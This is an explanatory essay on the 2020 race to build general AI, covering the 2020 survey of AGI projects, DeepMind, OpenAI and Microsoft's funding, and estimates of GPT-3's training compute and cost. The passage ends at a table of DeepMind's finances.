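# The competition to build general AI in 2020 and its effect on the pace of progress

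## What was being raced for, and how speed is measured

The competition to build general AI is a rivalry among a few research laboratories, and the companies and governments behind them, to create a machine with abilities about as broad as a human's. In 2020 the best-known contenders were DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory in which Microsoft had invested $1 billion the year before. No such machine existed, and many computer scientists thought it was decades away. The rivalry still mattered, because it drew money and talented people towards the most capable systems, and because some participants feared that whoever hurried would skimp on safety. It is harder to tell whether the rivalry also made the technology advance faster, though people who speak of an "AI race" often assume it did.

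### General and narrow AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, while narrow AI handles one kind of task. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) illustrates the difference with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else. All AI on sale at the time was narrow, including voice assistants, face recognition and the software that routes Amazon's orders. In *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I.*, the Fortune journalist Kahn (2020) called AGI "a purely theoretical technology".

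Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a system could be general without being very sophisticated, and they use separate terms for AI that matches human intelligence (human-level AI) and AI that far exceeds it (superintelligence). Other writers include a level of ability in their definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), uses a much more demanding definition, under which a system must be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and able to pursue complex goals by itself over long periods.

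Whether a system counts as AGI therefore depends on the definition. A system that outperformed people at most paid work but fell short of the best mathematicians would be AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's. Two laboratories can both say they are building AGI and mean different systems. A laboratory can also come to emphasize AGI less. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put less weight on AGI than the Charter did.

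### What goes into an AI system

Nearly all the systems discussed here are neural networks, software loosely based on the brain. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the network's first outputs are random too. To train the network, a program feeds in an example, such as the pixels of a photograph, and the network turns it into an output, such as the label "dog". The program then measures how far that output is from the right answer ("cat"), calculates which way each parameter would have to move to shrink the error slightly, and shifts them all by a small step. It repeats this with more examples, and after enough steps the network gives good outputs even for photographs that were not in the training data. The method is called deep learning because the arithmetic runs through many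 layers.

Every step costs arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. For language models there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words, or pieces of words, in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to produce each output (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to calculate the corrections. Training a network with a billion parameters on 20 billion pieces of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Doubling both the size of the network and the amount of text quadruples the number of operations.

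Compute and data are thus two inputs to progress. A third is algorithms, meaning the design of the network and its training procedure. A better algorithm reaches the same error with less compute. The fourth is the researchers who find the algorithms and decide which training runs are worth paying for. They were so scarce in 2020 that the top ones earned six- and sometimes seven-figure salaries, as Kahn reported. AI systems have since become an input too, and OpenAI expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

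Researchers openly disagreed about which input mattered most. Some thought that deep learning would need an addition such as logical rules before it could lead to AGI. Among those who thought deep learning sufficient, some favored better algorithms and others favored size. OpenAI belonged to the size camp. It had trained a team of five programs to play the video game Dota 2, each with 159 million parameters, on the equivalent of 45,000 years of human play. Few outsiders shared its confidence. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, told Kahn that there was no evidence that larger networks would suddenly show common sense, and the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht asked whether OpenAI had heard of diminishing returns. Scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how error falls as size, data and compute grow, would soon become the size camp's best argument. The dispute matters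 to the race because a rich follower could catch up by spending if size is what counts, but money alone might not be enough if the leader has an unpublished idea.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and the Google problem

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with the stated aim of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In 2013 the company showed a program that had taught itself to play seven Atari games and played three of them better than people do. Google bought DeepMind the next year for a reported $650 million, although Kahn notes that the company had no product or revenue. Facebook had also wanted to buy DeepMind, and set up its own laboratory under the researcher Yann LeCun.

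Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and an early investor in DeepMind, made money from its sale to Google but disliked the deal. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to him that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. In a passage that Tom's Hardware reproduces, he added that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Both men were among the founders of OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit later that year.

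The comparison with Google also determined how much funding was announced. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", he wrote in an email quoted by Fortune (2024). The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors.

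Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case went to trial. Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026), in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, report his testimony that he had wanted a nonprofit that would publish its code and be "some sort of counterpoint" to Google. OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit structure and had left when he could not get full control. Both sides had reasons to shade their accounts of this dispute over money and control. The wish to offset Google is better supported, because it appears in the 2015 emails, years before the lawsuit.

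Governments came in at about the same time. In 2017 China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

### Three rivalries under one word

Laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI were competing to be the first to reach a scientific goal. Their public victories at Atari, Go and Dota 2 helped them recruit. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) describes industry research groups competing for a limited pool of talented researchers.

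The companies that funded the laboratories also had commercial aims. According to Kahn, DeepMind's successes made Alphabet look like the leader in everyday AI as well, which helped it hire and perhaps helped it sell cloud computing. Microsoft needed to respond, and its investment in OpenAI made it the preferred partner for commercializing OpenAI's technology. Some of the money also came back to Microsoft, because OpenAI agreed to rent computing only from it. The investment did not give Microsoft ownership of any AGI. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told Kahn that firms like these cared mostly about better narrow AI. A company can do very well at that even if AGI is never built, and several companies can do well at once.

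In 2020, the evidence for a race was weakest for competition between states for power over one another. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project and concluded that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, though they searched public sources, mainly in English, and would have missed a secret programme. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) called the "arms race" framing wrong and counterproductive. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, agreed that there was no arms race but warned that believing in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. Race rhetoric, meaning public talk of a race, can have effects even when there is no race.

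That rhetoric has since grown much louder in Washington. Even so, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the actual race to AGI as one between companies headquartered mostly in the United States.

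Part of the disagreement is about what "race" means. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, an actor races to AGI if its decisions about frontier development are driven mainly by the aim of getting there first, and a race must have a definite end point. Countries compare their national incomes, but "there is no GDP race". By this definition, the fight over cloud customers is ordinary competition. A looser definition is more useful for studying speed. Under it, an actor is racing when it develops AI faster than it would if no rival could get there first. A laboratory, a company or a state can race in this sense, and one actor's racing can start another's. Microsoft, for example, funded OpenAI's pursuit of a scientific goal because it was worried about its own markets.

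### Three meanings of pace

Someone who claims that AI is speeding up may mean its inputs, what systems can do, or how often new systems appear, and these can change at different rates.

Inputs are the easiest to count, but they can mislead. When several laboratories bid for the same few researchers, spending on salaries rises whether or not anyone does more research. Training compute is a better guide because it leaves prices out, but it doesn't reflect better algorithms, which can raise ability without more compute.

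Measured capability is closer to what people care about. Frontier capabilities are what the most capable systems at a given date can do, and their pace is the rate at which scores on a fixed set of tests rise. Suppose a score gains five points each time training compute doubles. If compute doubles every six months, it grows exponentially while the score rises by a steady ten points a year. If the doubling time stretches to a year, compute still grows exponentially, but the score rises only half as fast. One observer could then truthfully report exponential growth in compute while another reports a slowdown in capability.

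The tests are also a weak point. Rendall and colleagues remark that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and describe current assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate. The think tank CEPA complains that there are so many statistics on which country leads, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". Statistics on the speed of progress have the same problem.

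Another measure of speed is the time between releases, which is what the public sees. A company that used to release one model a year can spread the same gain across four, which cuts the interval to three months but leaves the frontier in the same place at the end of the year. Pressure from competitors is an obvious reason to do so. Releases can also lag behind capability. In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues a text from a few sentences, but withheld the most powerful version for nine months because it feared misuse. Kahn reports that critics suspected a bid for publicity. A chronology of public releases would therefore date that capability nine months too late.

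People also mistake surprise and lag for the pace of progress. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at Go in 2016, most AI researchers had expected such a result to take at least another decade. Their forecasts were wrong, but that does not show whether progress had sped up. Lag is the time a follower takes to match a capability after the leader reaches it. Rivalry may shorten the lag a great deal, so that five companies soon offer what only one did before, without making the leader move any faster than it would have alone.

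### Compared with what?

To say that competition sped up AI is to compare the world with another one. Write F₁(t) for the frontier at date t as it actually was, and F₀(t) for the frontier at the same date had there been fewer or slower rivals. The effect of competition is the difference:

F₁(t) − F₀(t)

One can also express it in time, as the number of months by which a given capability came early. Either way, nobody observes F₀.

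Comparing the pace of progress before and after a new rival appeared does not show how much the rivalry contributed. Chips improved over these years and laboratories published many of their methods, so a laboratory with no rivals would have advanced too. Progress also attracted rivals. DeepMind's Atari result drew the interest of Google and Facebook, and Google's purchase of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. The number of rivals and the pace of progress would therefore tend to rise together even if rivalry added nothing.

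The estimated effect of competition also depends on the alternative it is compared with. One alternative is a world without OpenAI, in which its researchers would have worked elsewhere. Its first chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google Brain, Google's AI laboratory, and might have stayed there. Part of what OpenAI achieved would then have happened at Google, perhaps later and perhaps just as soon. A second alternative puts all the researchers and computers in one organization, which would duplicate less work but might feel less urgency. In a third, all the rivals remain but agree on pacing, which means deliberately developing capabilities more slowly than is technically possible. There is no reason to expect the three comparisons to give the same estimate, or even to show the same direction of effect, since competition could speed up progress relative to one alternative and slow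 it relative to another.

Two of OpenAI's founders have made claims of this kind. In a 2015 email, Altman assumed that AGI would come with or without them, so a new laboratory would mainly change who got there first. Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that founding OpenAI had ended up accelerating the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Both could be right, since a technology that is bound to arrive can still arrive early. Musk's evidence was the rise of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had started and which had become one of the leaders. This shows that OpenAI's founding led to more competitors, but not how fast Google and DeepMind would have moved without them. Musk was also not a neutral witness, because he had a competing AI company, xAI, and a judge had dismissed his suit against OpenAI two months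 before.

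## Who was building general AI in 2020

How much an extra rival speeds up progress depends on who counts as a rival. The fullest list for 2020 comes from a survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilization. They tried to find every project in the world working towards AGI, and found 72. Most of those projects had no realistic chance of leading the field, and the list leaves out at least one group that did.

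### How the survey worked

Between June and September 2020, the three researchers looked for projects in public sources, mostly in English. They searched Google, academic databases, the company directory Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, read the field's journal and conference proceedings, and followed up tips from readers of an earlier survey. For each project they recorded the type of institution, the country, the stated goals, any military connections, whether it published its code, how it dealt with safety, and roughly how many people worked on it.

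A project qualified for the list if it was trying to build AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence and had shown some activity, even just a blog post, since the start of 2018. Uber AI Labs therefore qualified, although Uber had just shut it down during the pandemic layoffs. Projects to simulate whole brains also qualified, because a working copy of a brain would have general intelligence.

The most consequential rule excluded projects that worked only on deep learning unless they explicitly aimed at AGI. This was partly for practical reasons, since there were far too many such projects to examine individually and they would have dominated the list. But the rule made a laboratory's place on the list depend on how it described itself, and a laboratory can work toward AGI without saying so or claim to work on it while doing little. Fitzgerald and colleagues found another 39 projects that advertised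 a focus on AGI but showed little or no work on it. They kept these separate and suspected that some were using the term to attract attention.

### What the survey found

The 72 projects had a presence in 37 countries, though their headquarters were in only 23. Almost half (32) were based in the United States, five in China and four in Britain. Private companies ran 39 of them, at least in part, and universities ran 15. Another six belonged to publicly traded companies. Only three were in government, two of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

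Nine projects had identifiable military connections. Most were American university groups funded for basic research by bodies such as the Office of Naval Research. The main exceptions were Cyc, a Texas project that had analyzed terrorism for the US military, and Soar, whose spin-off company advertised military applications. The researchers could not tell whether another 61 projects had military connections, so the true number may be higher than nine.

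Eighteen projects had some dedicated safety effort, 12 acknowledged the problem without working on it, and four dismissed it. The other 38 had published too little for the researchers to classify them, though some may have been doing safety work in private. The count of 18 may also be too high, because the survey accepted weak evidence. For one small company, the only evidence of active safety work it gives is the company's description of its own AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable.

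The projects' stated goals should be read with the same caution. Of the 72 projects, 38 gave benefiting humanity as a goal and 26 gave advancing knowledge. Only three said they wanted to make a profit, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded what projects wrote about themselves and presumed that more sought profit than said so.

### Growth since 2017

The institute's earlier survey, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), counted 45 projects, most of them academic or corporate. The 2020 count of 72 looks like growth of 60 percent in three years.

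Nearly all of the increase from the 45 projects Baum counted in 2017 to the 72 active in 2020 comes from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched Crunchbase and GitHub, which Baum had not used. When they applied this wider search to 2017 as well, they found 25 projects he had missed, which brought that year's total to 70. By 2020, 13 of those 70 were inactive, 57 were still active, and another 15 had started.

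| | 2017, first count | 2017, wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Small or small-to-medium | 25 | 49 | 53 |
| Medium | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-to-large or large | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| In private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| In universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |

Even the wider search may undercount the projects active in 2020. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public website until later, so only a later search could find them. If the search missed a similar number in 2020, the true increase would be about eight projects instead of two, which is still modest.

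The row for the biggest projects is the same in 2017 and 2020. No new project of the top two sizes appeared, even though excitement about AI rose over those three years and the later search was much more thorough. Private companies gained seven projects in that time, while universities lost six, mostly because the academics in charge retired or moved to other work.

### Why 72 is a poor count of rivals

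Thirty of the projects had around five full-time people or fewer, and some looked like one person's hobby. The largest projects had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. Fitzgerald and colleagues put four in their top category: DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

The last two projects were simulating brains. Blue Brain, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, was building a detailed digital reconstruction of a mouse's brain. The Human Brain Project brought together about 140 European institutions in a ten-year program sponsored by the European Commission. Its stated purposes included understanding cognition, studying disease and reducing animal experiments. A study of rivalry can leave both projects out because neither was trying to build AGI before DeepMind, though either might conceivably have contributed to it one day.

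That leaves two large corporate projects, DeepMind and OpenAI, which differed greatly in size. The survey's top category started at about 50 people. According to Kahn, DeepMind employed about 900 at the beginning of 2020 and OpenAI had 120 researchers. One figure counts employees and the other researchers, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

Many of the projects had ties to one another. DeepMind and OpenAI did safety research together. Microsoft had its own project on the list and invested in OpenAI. Marcus Hutter, the Australian academic behind AIXI, a mathematical theory of general intelligence, was on leave at DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw such ties as signs that the community was at least partly cooperating, whereas earlier writers had often assumed simple competition. They saw the six projects that operated in both China and the United States as a similar sign.

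This is true, but links of this kind are compatible with hard competition. Two laboratories can write a safety paper together and still each want to build the stronger system. Of the six projects that spanned China and the United States, Baidu's and Tencent's were counted because each company had an office in America, which a company may also open to hire a competitor's engineers. The survey was not designed to test whether any project worked faster because of another, and the projects' public statements do little to settle the question. GoodAI, a company in Prague, promised to develop safe general AI "as fast as possible" but also insisted that building it "is not a race".

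### The main laboratories

DeepMind started from the premise that AI had to be general. Hassabis, who has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, expected ideas from the human brain to guide the work. The company tested its programs on games, and in 2019 one of them, AlphaStar, outranked 99.8 percent of human players of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players manage an economy and an army at once. A DeepMind group also adapted its research for the rest of Alphabet. The company said that one of its algorithms helped cut the cost of cooling Google's data centers by 40 percent, and that others extended the battery life of Android phones and generated the voice of Google's digital assistant.

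OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a for-profit company, which it had set up in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit would own any AGI that OpenAI built. Besides its Dota 2 team and the language program GPT-2, OpenAI had built a robotic hand that could usually unscramble a Rubik's cube without dropping it.

Fitzgerald and colleagues left Google Brain out of the 72 because they judged it "not sufficiently focused on AGI", although its researchers had worked with DeepMind on the subject. Kahn describes it as a group whose algorithms improved Google's search engine, translation and maps. It had the talent and computers to compete, but building general AI was not its declared aim.

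In 2017 Microsoft announced a unit, Microsoft Research AI, under the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. It brought together more than 100 researchers from different branches of AI. One of its aims was to build more general and flexible AI, but much of its work had little to do with that. Kahn reports that Microsoft's laboratories had produced nothing as striking as DeepMind's or Google Brain's results, and he reads the company's investment in OpenAI as an admission that its laboratories were falling behind.

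In their survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues counted one medium-sized project at Facebook AI Research, CommAI, which aimed to develop general-purpose software agents for everyday tasks. The laboratory itself was larger and worked on much else. The survey team also looked hard for AGI projects at Amazon, Apple and the Chinese company Alibaba, among others, and found none.

The five Chinese projects were a mixed group:

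- Baidu Research, part of the search company, had claimed in 2018 to be working on AGI, but by 2020 the subject no longer seemed to be a significant theme there.
- Tencent AI Lab had built a program that beat top players of the mobile game Honor of Kings. Tencent said the program would help it towards AGI, yet the laboratory's website did not list AGI as an interest.
- The Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, modeled the brain and built robots based on it. It was the only one of the five that reached medium size.
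- The China Brain Project, also at the Academy, combined neuroscience with brain-inspired computing. Four years after its announcement, the researchers could not find a website for it.
- He4o was the work of one programmer, Jia Xiaogang, on GitHub.

Both of the Academy's projects count among the nine with military connections because they had worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

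Only two large laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, openly aimed to build AGI and were in a position to compete for it. Google Brain, Microsoft, Facebook and perhaps Baidu and Tencent also had the means, but their aims were vaguer. There were fewer competitors when counted by owner or sponsor, because Alphabet owned both DeepMind and Google Brain, and Microsoft backed OpenAI as well as its own unit.

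### Would size be enough?

DeepMind and OpenAI also disagreed about method. OpenAI was betting on larger models, and few outsiders supported the bet. Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that larger models kept solving problems that had looked impossible. But OpenAI's claim was somewhat weaker than the one its critics attacked. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called ever-larger networks an important avenue to explore, which did not rule out the need for something besides size.

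Gary Marcus doubted that common sense would emerge from making systems larger. He also told Kahn that OpenAI had not shown that its systems could build representations of the world, and that no system would reach general intelligence without them. Marcus had a stake in an alternative approach, having co-founded the start-up that became Uber AI Labs, which wanted machines to learn from less data than deep learning needs. Zachary Lipton, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought OpenAI's research largely resembled everyone else's and accused the company of manipulating the press to raise money. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this and asked people to judge the company by the impact of its work.

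DeepMind took a broader approach around this time. MuZero and AlphaFold 2 both used plenty of computing power, but each also depended on a new design. DeepMind's earlier game programs had been given the rules of chess or Go and used them to look ahead. MuZero, first described in late 2019, learned by playing, without being given the rules. It built an internal model that predicted the immediate reward of a move, how good the resulting position was, and which moves were worth considering next, and it used this model to plan ahead. MuZero matched its predecessor at Go, chess and shogi, and also did well at Atari games, whose rules nobody could have written down in a convenient form. AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins in November 2020, with an accuracy that often rivaled laboratory measurement. It was very valuable but narrow AI, because its designers had built knowledge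 about proteins into the network.

Ben Recht's question about diminishing returns got a numerical answer within days of Kahn's article. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how a language model's error in predicting the next word changes with training compute. With the compute divided sensibly between a larger network and more text, the error L fell as a power of the compute C:

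L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. Another 11 percent fall takes another tenfold increase in compute. Recht was therefore right that returns diminish, but they diminished along a smooth curve that held over many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could estimate in advance how much a larger model would improve. And a small fall in error could come with a large gain in what the model could do, as happened with GPT-3 a few months later.

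Marcus's prediction about common sense has fared worse. HellaSwag, a test published in 2019, involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. People got more than 95 percent of the questions right, and the best programs at the time got fewer than 48 percent. That gap looked like good evidence for Marcus's view, but in 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 95.3 percent for GPT-4. A multiple-choice test captures only part of common sense, however, and some of the questions may have leaked into the training text.

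There is also evidence against his doubt about representations, though on a much smaller scale. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. The network was small, so its size doesn't explain the result. But Othello is far simpler than the real world and has fixed rules, so this doesn't show that a language model represents the real world accurately.

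It is still unclear whether scale alone would have been enough, because laboratories went on to use other methods too. They trained their models on human ratings and by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, and gave them tools such as search engines. This makes it hard to tell how much of the later progress came from scale.

The success of large language models was a bigger problem for the survey's list of contenders. Fitzgerald and colleagues had warned that the field would look substantially different from their description if deep learning could lead to AGI. GPT-2 and its successors use a network design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Several of those researchers worked at Google Brain, the laboratory the survey had left off its list.

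## Money and computing power behind the leading labs

Google published the transformer's design, so anyone could copy it. Training a large transformer was harder, because it took thousands of specialized chips and the software to make them work as one machine. A few big companies had both, and by 2020 DeepMind and OpenAI each relied on one of these companies. OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft show most clearly how rivalry led to funding, because two court cases have made the private correspondence public.

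### OpenAI outgrows its donors

At first Microsoft was worried about Amazon. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it listed Amazon's cloud business among its donors, and within hours Nadella asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found his message among more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits from Musk's lawsuit. Amazon was providing OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016 Altman got Microsoft to donate $50 million of computing over three years, and OpenAI moved to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In internal slides, Microsoft predicted a "halo effect" for its new offering of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most laboratories use to train neural networks.

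According to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk, Sutskever told him in June 2017 that the laboratory needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. In July he proposed going from 600 to 5,000, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for the next year. He expected hardware spending to keep rising exponentially, but believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough for AGI.

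Musk asked Nadella that June for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs to train the Dota 2 programs. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, calculated the cost and called the deal a "non-starter". OpenAI then bought the computing from Google, the company it had been founded to counterbalance. According to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*, Nadella testified that by 2018 the bills had grown too large for Microsoft to treat as a marketing expense. Microsoft's head of AI research, Harry Shum, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI.

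In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk wrote that the laboratory needed billions of dollars a year and had no chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change. He was not a detached judge of its prospects, since he had earlier wanted Tesla to absorb it. Nine days before Musk wrote this, Altman had told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. But Altman wanted it to grow much further. In March 2019 OpenAI created its for-profit company and said it would have to invest billions in computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019).

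### What worried Microsoft in June 2019

In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, admitted that he had been highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing at "game-playing" stunts (Scott, 2019). He took them more seriously once they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily reproduce. The email became public, heavily redacted, through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google (Fortune, 2024).

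Scott's example was BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters that Google had published in 2018. Microsoft had the design but took about six months to train a copy because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had had the model for at least six months before Microsoft began, so Scott reckoned it had gained a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

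Nadella forwarded the email that evening to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and told her it explained why he wanted to invest. That month, Scott and Hood asked the board for $1 billion in a confidential memo. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Scott warned the board that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results. He wrote that without OpenAI, gaps in experience and talent would make Microsoft's own program slow and risky. He also wanted a customer that would strain Azure enough to show what Microsoft needed to build. Google already had such users in its own laboratories.

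Others at Microsoft were less convinced. Nadella said in a deposition that Gates wanted the company to do its own research. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it computing power than from a share of its profits.

Google's work on BERT followed a result from OpenAI. Jacob Devlin and colleagues, who built BERT, made its smaller version the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model so that they could compare the two. That GPT model had used Google's transformer. Some of this was ordinary science, in which groups build on each other's published work and nobody needs to feel threatened, but fear of a rival was clearly a factor in Microsoft's decision to spend.

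Scott's email is better evidence of motive than anything the executives said in court, because he wrote it privately and years before Musk sued. Still, he was arguing for a large purchase, and the redactions may hide other reasons. The readable passages are about search, email and infrastructure and contain nothing about reaching AGI first, which points to a commercial motive. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the claims as untimely, so the case did not settle the question of motive either.

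### The terms of the billion

Microsoft and OpenAI announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI on 22 July 2019. OpenAI (2019) named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for commercializing technology short of AGI. It said that selling a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would have changed its focus. Some observers suspected that Microsoft was paying mostly in Azure credits, but OpenAI's Greg Brockman said the investment was cash, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). Microsoft also got an option to invest a second billion.

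The for-profit company capped what its investors could earn. An investor who put in an amount I and negotiated a multiple k could receive at most:

k × I

OpenAI capped investors' returns at a multiple of what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors' cap was 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion. Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that Microsoft was not part of that round and that OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's multiple. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told her colleagues that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and therefore not "terribly constraining".

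In January 2023 Microsoft's president projected a return of $92 billion on the company's cumulative investment of $13 billion in OpenAI, or about seven times the investment. Under a footnote described in GeekWire's account of testimony by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, the return would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling in about four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A renegotiated agreement removed the caps on Microsoft's returns in 2025. Nadella said in court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

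The cap also did not limit the investor's influence. Major decisions at the for-profit company needed the approval of partners who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it effectively had a veto. If that percentage counts Microsoft's full $1 billion, the other partners together had contributed less than $180 million. This is consistent with Nadella's testimony, reported by Quartz (2026), that other potential investors had declined to invest in OpenAI.

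### From the contract to GPT-3

Microsoft and OpenAI built their first supercomputer together within six months of the deal, and Microsoft announced it in May 2020. It had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores, and Microsoft claimed it would rank among the five most powerful publicly known supercomputers. OpenAI used the partnership's computing power to train GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, which it described in a paper later in May.

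GPT-3 read about 300 billion pieces of text during training, so the approximation for training compute gives:

C ≈ 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

OpenAI published nearly the same number, 3.14 × 10²³, but no price. The best-known estimate came from Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. It assumed that one V100, the Nvidia chip OpenAI used, would perform 28 trillion useful operations a second and cost $1.50 an hour. That comes to about 6.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per dollar, and dividing the training compute by it gives $4.7 million. (Lambda's own figure was $4.6 million.)

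Both assumptions can move. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by David Patterson and colleagues at Google and Berkeley, puts the run at 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s, with each chip performing 24.6 trillion operations a second. That makes 3.55 million GPU-hours. The hourly price then depends on who is paying:

| Assumption | GPU-hours | Price per hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
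| Lambda's speed, discounted rental | 3.1 million | $1.50 | $4.7 million |
| Patterson's speed, discounted rental | 3.55 million | $1.50 | $5.3 million |
| Patterson's speed, Amazon's list price | 3.55 million | $3.06 | $10.9 million |
| Patterson's speed, chips bought at $10,000 each and used for three years | 3.55 million | $0.38 | $1.4 million |

The last row is a rough illustration that leaves out electricity, networking and buildings. It shows why a laboratory inside a cloud company had an advantage, as it could use chips at close to what they cost the owner. None of the rows includes salaries, the smaller models OpenAI trained first, or failed runs. A reasonable estimate of what an outside customer would have paid to rent the computing for the final run is $5–11 million, but the whole project cost more.

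These numbers make it less obvious that Microsoft's $1 billion investment made GPT-3 arrive sooner. The final run cost about 1% of that amount or less, and by Altman's account OpenAI already had enough money for two years. With 5,000 GPUs of the same kind, the run would have taken a month instead of two weeks. But nobody could simply rent thousands of GPUs with fast enough connections between them. Buying 10,000 at $10,000 each would have cost $100 million without networking, which was most of what the nonprofit had ever raised. A lab short of money would also have had to think harder before risking millions on one experiment.

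Some of the computing power also came from Microsoft's own researchers. Nadella testified that the company couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce resources from its own teams. The investment therefore increased the total effort by less than its full amount. If OpenAI used the machines better than Microsoft's researchers would have, the investment still advanced the field, but by less than its size suggests.

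### DeepMind's bill

After Google bought DeepMind, the lab did not need outside investors because its parent company provided all its funding. DeepMind's annual filings at Companies House, the British company register, show how much it received.

| £ million | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 103 | 266 | 826 |
| Expenses | 568 | 717 | 780 |
| Profit or loss | −470 | −477 | +44 |

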